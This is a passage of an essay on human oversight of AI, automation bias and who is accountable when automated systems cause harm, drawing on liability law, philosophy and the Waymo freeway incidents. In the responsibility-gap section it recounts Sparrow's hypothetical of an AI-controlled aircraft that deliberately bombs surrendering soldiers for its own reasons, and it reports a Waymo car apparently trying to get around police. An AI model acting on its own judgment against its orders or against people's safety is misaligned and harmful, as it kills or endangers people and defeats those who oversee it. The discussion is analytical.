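| Radiologist overturns 1% of correct outputs | 50 | 30 | about 10 | about 30 |
| Same radiologist, better software | 10 | 6 | about 10 | about 14 |

In the first row, the radiologist finds most of the software's errors but still makes the results worse. In the second, a more careful radiologist makes them much better. In the third, that same radiologist makes them slightly worse, only because the software has improved and leaves fewer errors to correct. The radiologist would probably also correct a smaller share of those errors, since it is hard to stay alert for a mistake that occurs once in a hundred scans.

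Hospitals may still have reason to keep the radiologist as the software improves, because some errors are worse than others. If overturning a correct output only leads to another scan, while an uncorrected error can kill the patient, it may be worth accepting ten mistaken corrections to prevent one uncorrected error. On that weighting, the radiologist is useful in all three rows. The balance is different when an official overturns a correct decision to grant someone benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider worried about automation bias might design its system to encourage too many corrections, which can also violate people's rights.

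Abbink and colleagues give a related reason for caution about overrating human control. Giving a system more independence can make it safer, since alcohol, for example, does not impair a self-driving car. Neither reason counts against human control that is meant to protect dignity.

### Which remedies might help?

The arithmetic also shows how to judge a remedy. Suppose that training makes the radiologist in the second row more suspicious of the software. The radiologist now corrects 80% of its errors instead of 60%, but overturns 2% of its correct outputs instead of 1%. That means catching ten more errors but also overturning about ten more correct outputs, so the total barely changes, from about 30 to 29. A study that measured only the errors caught would make the training look like a success. Training is more likely to reduce the total if it teaches people where a particular system fails,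 so that they become more suspicious only in those cases.

Gaube and colleagues report that explanations, a popular remedy, have limited effectiveness. Neither an explanation nor greater transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. An explanation can also be persuasive when the output is wrong. A highlighted patch on a scan shows the radiologist where to look, but it may draw attention away from bleeding elsewhere. Uncertainty estimates and alerts may be more useful for deciding which cases need a closer look, though they depend on the system being uncertain when it is wrong. If the system labels a bulldozer "tank, 99%", the estimate misleads the operator.

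The system can also withhold its advice until the person has recorded a judgment. The radiologist would read the scan before seeing the software's findings, so the first reading would be independent and any disagreement would be visible. The AI Act gives some weight to this order of work, since it can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if the system is not meant to replace or influence, without proper human review, an assessment that a person has already completed. The method takes more time because the person has to do the whole task, and it cannot work where the software acts faster than anyone can judge. People may also drop a correct judgment once they see that the software disagrees.

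Reviewing fewer cases leaves more time for each. The official with 400 benefit decisions could spend six minutes on each of 80, but would have to choose those 80 well. If the software's errors are spread evenly, a random fifth of the cases will contain about a fifth of the errors. Reviewing the cases in which the software is least certain should find more, unless its errors are in cases where it is confident. A sensible official would review some of each, using the random cases to find errors that the software does not flag.

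Laux and Ruschemeier list workload, training, interface design, tiredness and task complexity among the factors that researchers associate with automation bias, but say that its causes and remedies in work with high-risk AI are uncertain. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for the bias before relying on it. They doubt that legislators will want to impose the cost of testing on every high-risk system, so they propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists keep up to date. A checklist would be cheaper, but it would show only that an organisation had adopted measures that worked elsewhere. The cost of a proper test seems modest for a weapon or a system that affects thousands of benefit claims.

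### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, thinks governments should stop treating human oversight as the solution. In his 2022 review of 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, summarised by Crick, Green argues that the policies often assign people tasks the evidence suggests they cannot reliably perform, and so may give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems.

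Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly accuses many claimants of fraud. If an official reviews the accusations, the agency can answer every complaint by saying that a person makes the final decision, instead of having to defend the software's error rate. It can say this even if the official has 72 seconds and almost never disagrees. The oversight requirement has then helped the agency introduce a system it might otherwise have had to reject, and has also given it someone to blame.

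Green would instead have institutions justify and evaluate their use of an algorithm, subject to democratic review and approval. The agency would have to show that using the software was appropriate, and politicians and the public could refuse it before it was used to accuse anyone.

Supporters of better oversight can accept Green's evidence and draw a different conclusion from it. Crick describes a 2024 article in which Laux looks beyond the individual reviewer to the institution, whose competence, information and incentives determine whether oversight is meaningful. If reviewers fail because they have 72 seconds, the agency can give them more time. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for finding such problems before a system goes into use. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other.

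A reviewer may also be useful for more than improving accuracy. Crick cites work by Crootof and colleagues showing that people in these systems play different roles, such as correcting errors, justifying decisions and slowing the process down. A welfare official who catches few of the software's mistakes can still explain a decision to a claimant and pass on an objection. But the agency should then state that this is the official's job and find another way to control the errors.

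Green's criticism is most convincing against rules that require only a person or a signature, and California's requirement could become one of these. It is less convincing against Article 14, which demands effective oversight, though it would apply to item 4(b) if regulators accepted a warning label as sufficient. The reply shows that oversight could work under better conditions, but not that a particular agency has created them, so the burden of proof can reasonably fall on whoever wants to use the system. Before the agency counts its officials as a safeguard, it should test them with realistic caseloads that include known software mistakes, and publish how many mistakes they fix and how many correct decisions they overturn.

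Some systems will fail such a test however well their owners design the job. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. If nobody can intervene in time, the owner has to narrow what the system may do, check it before use or decide not to use it. Adding another approver would only mean that more people might be held accountable for something they could not have stopped.

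## Assigning accountability for what the system does

Even if nobody could have stopped the drone in time, the bulldozer driver's family will want to know who is accountable for the death. An army's promise that someone is always accountable means little until the army also says what that person is accountable for, to whom and on what evidence.

### The parts of an accountability arrangement

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls the two sides of an accountability relation the actor, who explains, and the forum, which judges. For the drone strike, the army has to settle six things:

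- **Who answers:** the officer who launched the drone, and separately the official who approved its software.
- **For what:** the officer for the choice of area and hours, the official for accepting the test results.
- **To whom:** a court martial, a parliamentary committee or a civil court.
- **By what standard:** what a competent officer would have known and done with the time and information available.
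- **On what evidence:** the mission order, the drone's logs and the test records.
- **With what consequence:** a reprimand, dismissal, prison or compensation.

An accountability arrangement can fail because one part is missing. If the contractor owns the logs and refuses to release them, a court can summon the right officer and still not find out what the system did.

In *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, the lawyer Khachatryan proposes building a "responsibility matrix" into the logs of every military AI system, so that investigators can trace a fault to identifiable people years later. The logs would supply names and evidence, but the army would still need a body willing to use them. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler similarly distinguishes accountability from traceability, which is a technical record of how a system reached its output.

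### What each legal form requires

| Legal form | Who answers, and to whom | What the other side must show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A commander, to a criminal court | Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, and the commander knew or should have known but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it | Prison |
| State responsibility | A state, usually to another state | Conduct attributable to the state broke an international obligation | Reparation |
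| Negligence | A person or company, to a civil court | The defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | Damages |
| Product liability in the EU | A manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or distributor, to a civil court | The product was defective and the defect caused the damage | Compensation, without proof of fault |

Command responsibility is hard to apply to the drone. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, it applies only when subordinates have committed a crime. A drone cannot form criminal intent, so if no person meant to attack a civilian, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. The doctrine would still cover a commander who let operators knowingly use the drone against civilians. In other cases, a prosecutor would have to charge the commander directly and prove intent or knowledge.

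State responsibility avoids this difficulty because nobody has to find a guilty individual. Under the articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. But someone must still show that the state broke international law, and an attack based on a reasonable mistake may not qualify. The driver's family would also usually need their own government to take up the claim.

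Negligence depends on what a careful person would have done. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to a state Senate committee analysis. To win, a claimant may have to show which test a careful company would have run, but the company being sued holds most of the evidence.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) removes the need to prove carelessness. It counts software as a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

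The directive also addresses the shortage of evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant records, and the court presumes a defect if the manufacturer does not. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, a causal link or both, the court must also presume them once the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

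The rules cover only products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. According to the lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and twelve other states had drafts.

National versions of the directive will differ on a defence that matters a great deal for AI. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so even a strict regime can leave the victim of an unforeseeable failure without compensation. The directive lets states depart from this defence, and Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland will continue to exclude it.

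The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss or corruption of data that is never used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with an October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

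The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development too. That would fill a gap, because a manufacturer is not liable under the product directive if it proves that it neither sold the product nor put it into service. Recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

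### California's ban on blaming the AI

The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using one defence in civil cases, namely that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Barring a company from arguing that its AI agent acted by itself does not make anyone liable. The claimant must still prove negligence or some other ground, and the company can still dispute causation, point to someone else's fault or argue that no careful company would have foreseen the harm. That last argument is better for the claimant than the barred one, because the company has to discuss its own tests and precautions.

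### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Courts can make people pay without settling whether anyone deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
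2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator has it while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules of behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for such behaviour.
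5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Society therefore faces a growing class of harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. Learning by trial and error also makes some mistakes unavoidable, so the wait is not necessarily a sign of bad engineering.

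Premise 4 requires too much control. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but is to blame for leaving a dog that bites strangers loose at a party. If the lift's maker knew that long waits would sometimes happen, it could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate matter, even though it is the main one for most victims. Matthias's argument is strongest when no one could have foreseen even the kind of failure.

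Premise 3 also excludes software that stops learning before approval, because that software does not change its rules while in use. Its makers may still be unable to explain or predict what it does.

### Sparrow's argument about war crimes

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the problem to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The bombing is not a targeting error. The AI has reasons for it, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but they do not justify the killing.

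1. Fighting justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths in the war.
2. The candidates here are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the system made choices that they could neither predict nor control.
4. The officer is not responsible, because the orders influenced the machine's choice of target but did not determine it.
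5. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
6. So nobody can justly be held responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it would then risk punishing the officer for an act outside their control.

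The argument does not cover every weapon that finds its own target. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer may be responsible for its mistakes, just as they may be for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. A drone that confuses bulldozers with tanks seems to be this kind of weapon. Premise 4 applies only to machines that choose in some richer sense, and Wood denies that any machine chooses in that sense.

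Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that the existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. Premise 2 can also be challenged, because the list leaves out the ministry that bought the aircraft and the official who approved it. If they knew that the aircraft might kill prisoners for convenience, they are to blame for sending it to war, whatever the officer knew. But if they had good reason to think it would not, the gap remains.

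### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias and Sparrow focus too narrowly on blame. They distinguish four gaps:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone involved in an avoidable car crash has a legitimate excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
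| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system that citizens cannot scrutinise |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Engineers consider only a system's technical benefits |

The gaps have different causes, and machine learning is only one of them. Large organisations had culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people can contribute to a result that none of them clearly deserves the blame. Scholars call this the "problem of many hands".

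The distinction also helps show what legal reform can achieve. The EU's product directive can get an injured person compensated even if no one deserves blame, and its disclosure rules may produce some explanations, but it does not give doctors reasons they can offer a patient. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules are enough "legal solutionism" and recommend designing systems for meaningful human control instead.

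### Is there a gap at all?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap. Holding someone responsible can mean several things, including judging their character, asking for their reasons and changing how they behave. Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to accommodate new technologies, and that people can apply some of them to machines. For example, engineers can correct a machine that behaves badly.

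Correcting the drone would protect other bulldozer drivers, but it would do less for the family because it would not give them an apology or an explanation. Tigard's reply is therefore stronger against the claim that responsibility as a whole breaks down than against the claim that blame sometimes has no proper target.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that too many people are responsible, which is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can properly ask a person to give reasons for what he or she did. On this view, someone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against that type of harm is answerable for it, even without being at fault.

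Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death was just bad luck and had nothing to do with the driver. They are entitled to hear what happened and what precautions the driver took, though a short answer may be enough. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when people fail to do what they had reason to do, the same reason still applies and calls for the next best thing. A parent who breaks a promise to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

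If an autonomous lorry kills the child, many people may meet both conditions, including the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it, the compliance officers, the designers of the alerts and the user. For Kiener, the difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable people.

This makes good sense of what the parents are owed. It doesn't refute Matthias, however, because a person can be answerable in Kiener's sense without deserving blame, so the culpability gap could remain even with fifty people answerable. All fifty might also tell the parents that they had done their best, and the parents would still not know why the lorry failed to brake. Somebody has to put the answers together, so an organisation should name that person before an accident.

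The philosopher John Danaher accepts that gaps exist but argues that some are welcome. In a tragic choice, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, every option wrongs someone, and the person who chooses may carry the guilt for years. Letting a machine choose can spare people that burden. This is a reason to tolerate a gap in a few tragic choices, but it doesn't apply to the bulldozer strike, which was a mistake. A hospital should also be careful about who claims the benefit, because a gap could help managers who bought too few ventilators avoid blame.

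### The moral crumple zone

The wrong person can also be blamed. When a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may be blamed despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents in aviation and nuclear power.

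The operator with a twenty-second countdown and a cancel button is in this position. The log will record that a warning appeared, the button worked and the operator did not respond. It may not record that the picture was too blurred to reveal the bulldozer's blade, or that the unit had punished the last operator who cancelled an attack. Filler describes a matching pattern, "moral car washing", in which senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control, so accountability falls on people at the bottom of the hierarchy.

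The policy should still name the operator, because some operators are careless, but it should limit the operator's accountability to what the operator could have changed. Investigators could ask whether a well-trained substitute, given the same screen, time and orders, would probably have cancelled the attack. If not, they should examine the decisions of whoever set those conditions.

### Does the commander always answer?

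Many soldiers would resolve these puzzles by holding the commander responsible. Filler, writing for an American defence institute, puts the principle as "responsibility follows authority". If a warship collides with another vessel because of negligence while its captain is asleep, the US Navy still relieves the captain of command for failing to build a crew that could act responsibly without supervision. A commander who delegates a task to a machine likewise remains responsible for it.

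Filler also holds developers responsible for foreseeable flaws in the design, operators for their judgments in context, and states for the rules that govern the weapons. Commanders have to know when a system is reliable and when it is not, and in Filler's view those who cannot explain this have not earned the authority to use it.

This is convincing for most failures. If the test report mentioned bulldozers, the officer should have read it, and never having asked for a report is no excuse. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a British training card produced with help from the defence ministry's science laboratory, applies the same test to police dog handlers. A handler has done nothing wrong if a well-trained dog acts out of character because of an unexpected change in its surroundings, but may be entirely responsible if the change was predictable or the training was poor. The card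 adds that putting a device between a person and an outcome does not create an accountability gap.

Accountability is harder to assign when nobody could have foreseen the failure. Suppose the army has tested the drone against every vehicle in the region, and the officer picks an area without building sites. A farmer there has just covered a field with a new reflective sheet, which distorts the radar signal in a way no laboratory has recorded. The drone misidentifies the farmer's tractor as a tank and destroys it.

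The comparison with the captain fails here because the collision was negligent and the captain had shaped the crew that caused it. Better training or leadership by the officer would not have saved the farmer. Filler might reply that nobody should use a system they cannot reliably understand. But every complicated machine has some undiscovered faults, so this rule would either forbid all such machines or require someone to decide how much testing is enough. If that decision was also reasonable, nobody is to blame for the strike.

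Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that an officer could accept responsibility in advance, in exchange for the prestige of the post. Such an agreement could make it fair to expect the officer to resign. It is harder to see how it could make the officer guilty of a crime, because a person cannot become guilty of murder just by agreeing to accept responsibility.

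The officer still has to explain the launch, preserve the records and stop further flights over such sheeting. The state can compensate the family. So the commander remains answerable whatever the tool, but is not always to blame. But if another drone kills another farmer in the same way a month later, after the army has identified the cause, whoever let it fly is culpable.

### One crash, four contributors

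In the following invented case, a self-driving delivery van, sold in an EU country in 2027, hits a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle in the rain. The damage comes to €200,000. Four parties contributed:

| Party | Contribution | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Wrote an update that made the van worse at recognising people with bicycles in rain | Not testing that situation |
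| Van maker | Sent the update to every van after checking only overall accuracy | Releasing it without comparing errors by type |
| Delivery company | Had one supervisor watch twelve vans, when the manual allowed four | Ignoring the limit |
| Supervisor | Missed an alert three seconds before the crash | Very little, unless the supervisor was neglecting the job |

The supplier, the maker and the company could each have prevented the crash by acting properly. Each can truthfully say that another could have prevented it, but this excuses none of them. Blame does not have to add up to 100%, so the maker's carelessness does not reduce the supplier's blame.

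Compensation does have a fixed total. Under the directive, the pedestrian can claim the full €200,000 from the van maker. The maker cannot argue that the van was safe when sold, because it controlled the update. The delivery company's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the pedestrian. The maker can then try to recover a share from the supplier, unless the supplier was a small firm when it sold the software and the maker had waived that right by contract. The delivery company neither made nor sold the van, so any claim against it would fall under national law, probably for negligence.

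In California, the delivery company could not defend itself by saying that the van acted autonomously. It could argue that it had no reason to expect a faulty update, and it could ask the court to weigh the maker's fault against its own. But it could not use either argument to explain why it ignored the limit of four vans.

The supervisor is the easiest person to blame, since the log shows they didn't react to an alert. But if each van sends an alert every ten minutes, a supervisor watching twelve vans gets one every 50 seconds on average, compared with every two and a half minutes for four vans. Even a supervisor looking at the right screen would have had three seconds to understand the alert and stop the van. If the supervisor were dismissed, their replacement would still have to watch twelve vans.

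If the maker's insurer settles early, the civil claim ends and the pedestrian gets the money but may never learn why the update went out. To get that explanation, the country would need another forum, such as a road-safety investigator who can demand the test records from all three companies and publish the findings.

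## Deciding whether accountability can stand in for control

The delivery company in the van crash had one supervisor watching twelve vans, although the manual allowed at most four. If the company had known it would have to pay for every injury this caused, it might have hired two more supervisors without being ordered to. The main reason to think accountability could replace control is that an accountable party with enough knowledge and money will choose the right safeguards itself.

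### The case for replacement

A company that runs a system usually knows more about it than a regulator does. It has the test results, knows which faults are cheap to repair, and can change the software overnight. A rule requiring one supervisor for every four vans may be too lax on a wet night and wasteful once the software improves. A company that has to pay for injuries can look for the cheapest way to prevent them, which might be a better camera.

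The same reasoning can apply to people inside an organisation. A commander who expects to explain a strike to a court has a reason to ask beforehand how the drone handles bulldozers. If that expectation leads the commander to ask, nobody has to supervise every decision the commander or the drone makes.

### The case against

Critics reply that accountability depends on control and so cannot replace it. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V*, delivered at the Geneva talks in March 2026, that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. That goes too far, since a new defence minister may have to explain a predecessor's strike. But the claim is right about blame. As Sparrow warned, an army that gives up control may end up punishing officers for acts they could not prevent. If courts refuse to punish them, a responsibility gap remains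 and the threat of punishment loses its deterrent effect.

Compensation is different, because a company can fairly pay for harm it could not have prevented if it chose to run the system and kept the profits. But organisations often pass the burden to individuals who had no such choice. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, describes workers who have to justify AI-generated decisions that they did not make and often do not fully understand. Because these workers are in no position to improve the decisions, holding them accountable may only lead to better excuses.

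Critics also object that punishment comes too late, since a prison sentence for the officer would not bring back the driver of the bulldozer. Supporters of replacing control with accountability can answer that the threat of punishment influences decisions before the strike. Whether it does depends on what the accountable party expects to lose and whether people who expect to answer for their work do it more carefully.

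### What the threat of paying achieves

Imagine a company whose delivery vans have a 1% chance this year of causing €10 million worth of harm. Spending €50,000 on extra testing would cut that chance to 0.2% and reduce the expected harm by €80,000, from €100,000 to €20,000.

If the company always pays for the harm it causes, it will do the testing, because its total expected cost falls from €100,000 to €70,000. But if victims succeed in only half of all cases, perhaps because they cannot prove what went wrong, testing saves the company only €40,000 in expected payments, which is less than the €50,000 the testing costs. A company that cares only about money will then skip it, even though it would prevent €80,000 of expected harm. Victims would have to succeed more than 62.5% of the time (50,000 ÷ 80,000) for testing to save the company money.

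Weak enforcement is only one way for the incentive to fail.

| Situation | What the company expects to save by testing | Does it spend €50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full and knows the risk | €80,000 | Yes |
| It pays in half of all cases | €40,000 | No |
| It always pays, but has only €5 million | €40,000 | No |
| It always pays, but believes the risk without testing is 0.5% | €30,000 | No |
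| It pays in half of all cases, but courts double the damages | €80,000 | Yes |

The economist Steven Shavell identified the first three of these failures in 1984, when he compared liability with safety regulation. The responsible party may escape a lawsuit, be unable to pay, or know less about the risk than the regulator. Doubling the damages makes up for the chance of escaping a lawsuit only if the company has €20 million. Compulsory insurance solves the problem of payment, but it can weaken the company's incentive to test its vans. If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the company tests them, testing saves the company nothing. If the insurer inspects the tests and offers a large enough discount, the incentive returns, but the insurer then exercises some of the control.

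Rules can also be wasteful. If the vans were so old that testing them cost €100,000, a rule requiring the tests would make the company spend that much to prevent €80,000 of expected harm. A liable company would skip the tests, and might be right to, provided that €10 million measures the harm. A sum of money is a reasonable measure for a warehouse fire but a much less convincing one for a death, because the person who dies never receives it. Even perfect incentives would not prevent every death. If a thousand companies like this one tested their vans, the expected number of such harms would fall from ten to two.

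### Does accountability make people check more?

The calculation assumes that someone who stands to lose from a mistake will try harder to avoid it. Psychologists have tested this on people who work with automated aids.

Studies for NASA show how large the problem is without added accountability. In the first study Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and six times it recommended something the instruments contradicted.

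Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Failing to notice a problem because the machine gives no alert is called an *omission error*. Students with the aid also made *commission errors*, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations even though they knew that the instruments, unlike the aid, were always right. The aid still raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100.

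In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a flight simulation to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. This is good evidence that accountability can change how people use a machine. It also suggests that an employer should choose carefully what people answer for, since a reviewer who answers only for speed has no comparable reason to check the machine's output.

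Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports an earlier simulator experiment in which imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little. Those who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

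Later results are mixed too. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that helped identify targets. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more identification errors than those with an 80% reliable one, but the difference disappeared among accountable students.

Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, studied a task closer to ordinary office work. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard, then to do the same for a second job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. One group read that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that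 they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. This group checked no more than the control group did. A warning that such systems make errors increased checking on some measures.

So telling people in the instructions that they are responsible is weak evidence of a safeguard. How an employer describes the machine may matter as much. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an experiment in which more than 1,200 managers reviewed documents containing deliberate errors. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors and assigned nine percentage points less accountability to individuals. The effect may be limited to managers whose companies already put AI agents on the organisation chart. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that those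 managers checked 16% less intensively than they did with an unnamed AI tool.

All these experiments were short. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation, and in both an experimenter was present as an authority figure. Nobody knew how long the effect of accountability lasts, which matters for an operator who spends years monitoring a system that rarely goes wrong.

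The flight simulation was also an unusually favourable test of accountability, because participants had accurate instruments and a more careful participant could check a gauge and discover that the aid was wrong. The drone operator with a blurred picture and a twenty-second countdown has no such instrument to check, so extra motivation would achieve little.

### Driverless cars: the company answers and the regulator can stop it

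Like that operator, the occupant of a driverless car has little chance to notice a mistake and correct it in time. Britain has therefore moved many of the driver's duties to a company.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government authorises a vehicle's self-driving features if they pass a legal test. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the scheme's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorisation states how a person turns the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances it is meant to work.

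Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, such as its manufacturer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Someone sitting in a position to take control while the feature drives is a *user-in-charge*. With some exceptions, that person commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A licensed operator will be responsible for running vehicles that have no user-in-charge. Under a 2018 law, insurers must already compensate victims, according to Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*.

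This transfer is sensible because the company, unlike the passenger, can correct the software. The government also has powers of its own, so safety does not depend only on the company's fear of paying. It can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the company breaks a condition, or if a vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer passes the self-driving test. According to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, it can also suspend an authorisation temporarily if it suspects that there are grounds for withdrawal. The scheme is still unproven, as the government aims to implement it fully in 2027.

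The United States offers better evidence about safety. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The figures are strong evidence that a car can be safe with nobody driving it, but weaker evidence that accountability alone made it safe, because Waymo also needed permits and had to report to regulators. An average over all roads can also obscure a problem on one kind of road, just as the drone's overall accuracy obscured its problem with bulldozers.

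Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove onto sections closed for construction. In June it filed a voluntary recall of nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026). Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that freeway rides began gradually returning in late July.

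In November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around police who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order covered only California.

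Waymo seems close to the ideal company for the argument that accountability can replace control. Its name is on the cars, it can change the software, its parent can pay almost any damages, and it had already paused the service voluntarily. Even so, its correction failed. The incidents on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions, as Waymo stressed in a statement to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. There was therefore nothing to compensate, and liability gave nobody a way to stop the freeway service in November. The regulator could still treat the incidents as a warning of danger to workers in the next construction zone.

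Stopping an AI system can also cause harm. If passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway drive themselves instead, more of them may be hurt. The DMV limited this risk by banning only the freeway service, leaving the cars running on city streets, and stating what would end the ban. California's updated rules also provide for smaller interventions, such as requiring driverless vehicles to stay out of an area closed during a public safety incident and to leave if they are already inside, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

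### Military AI: promises without a regulator

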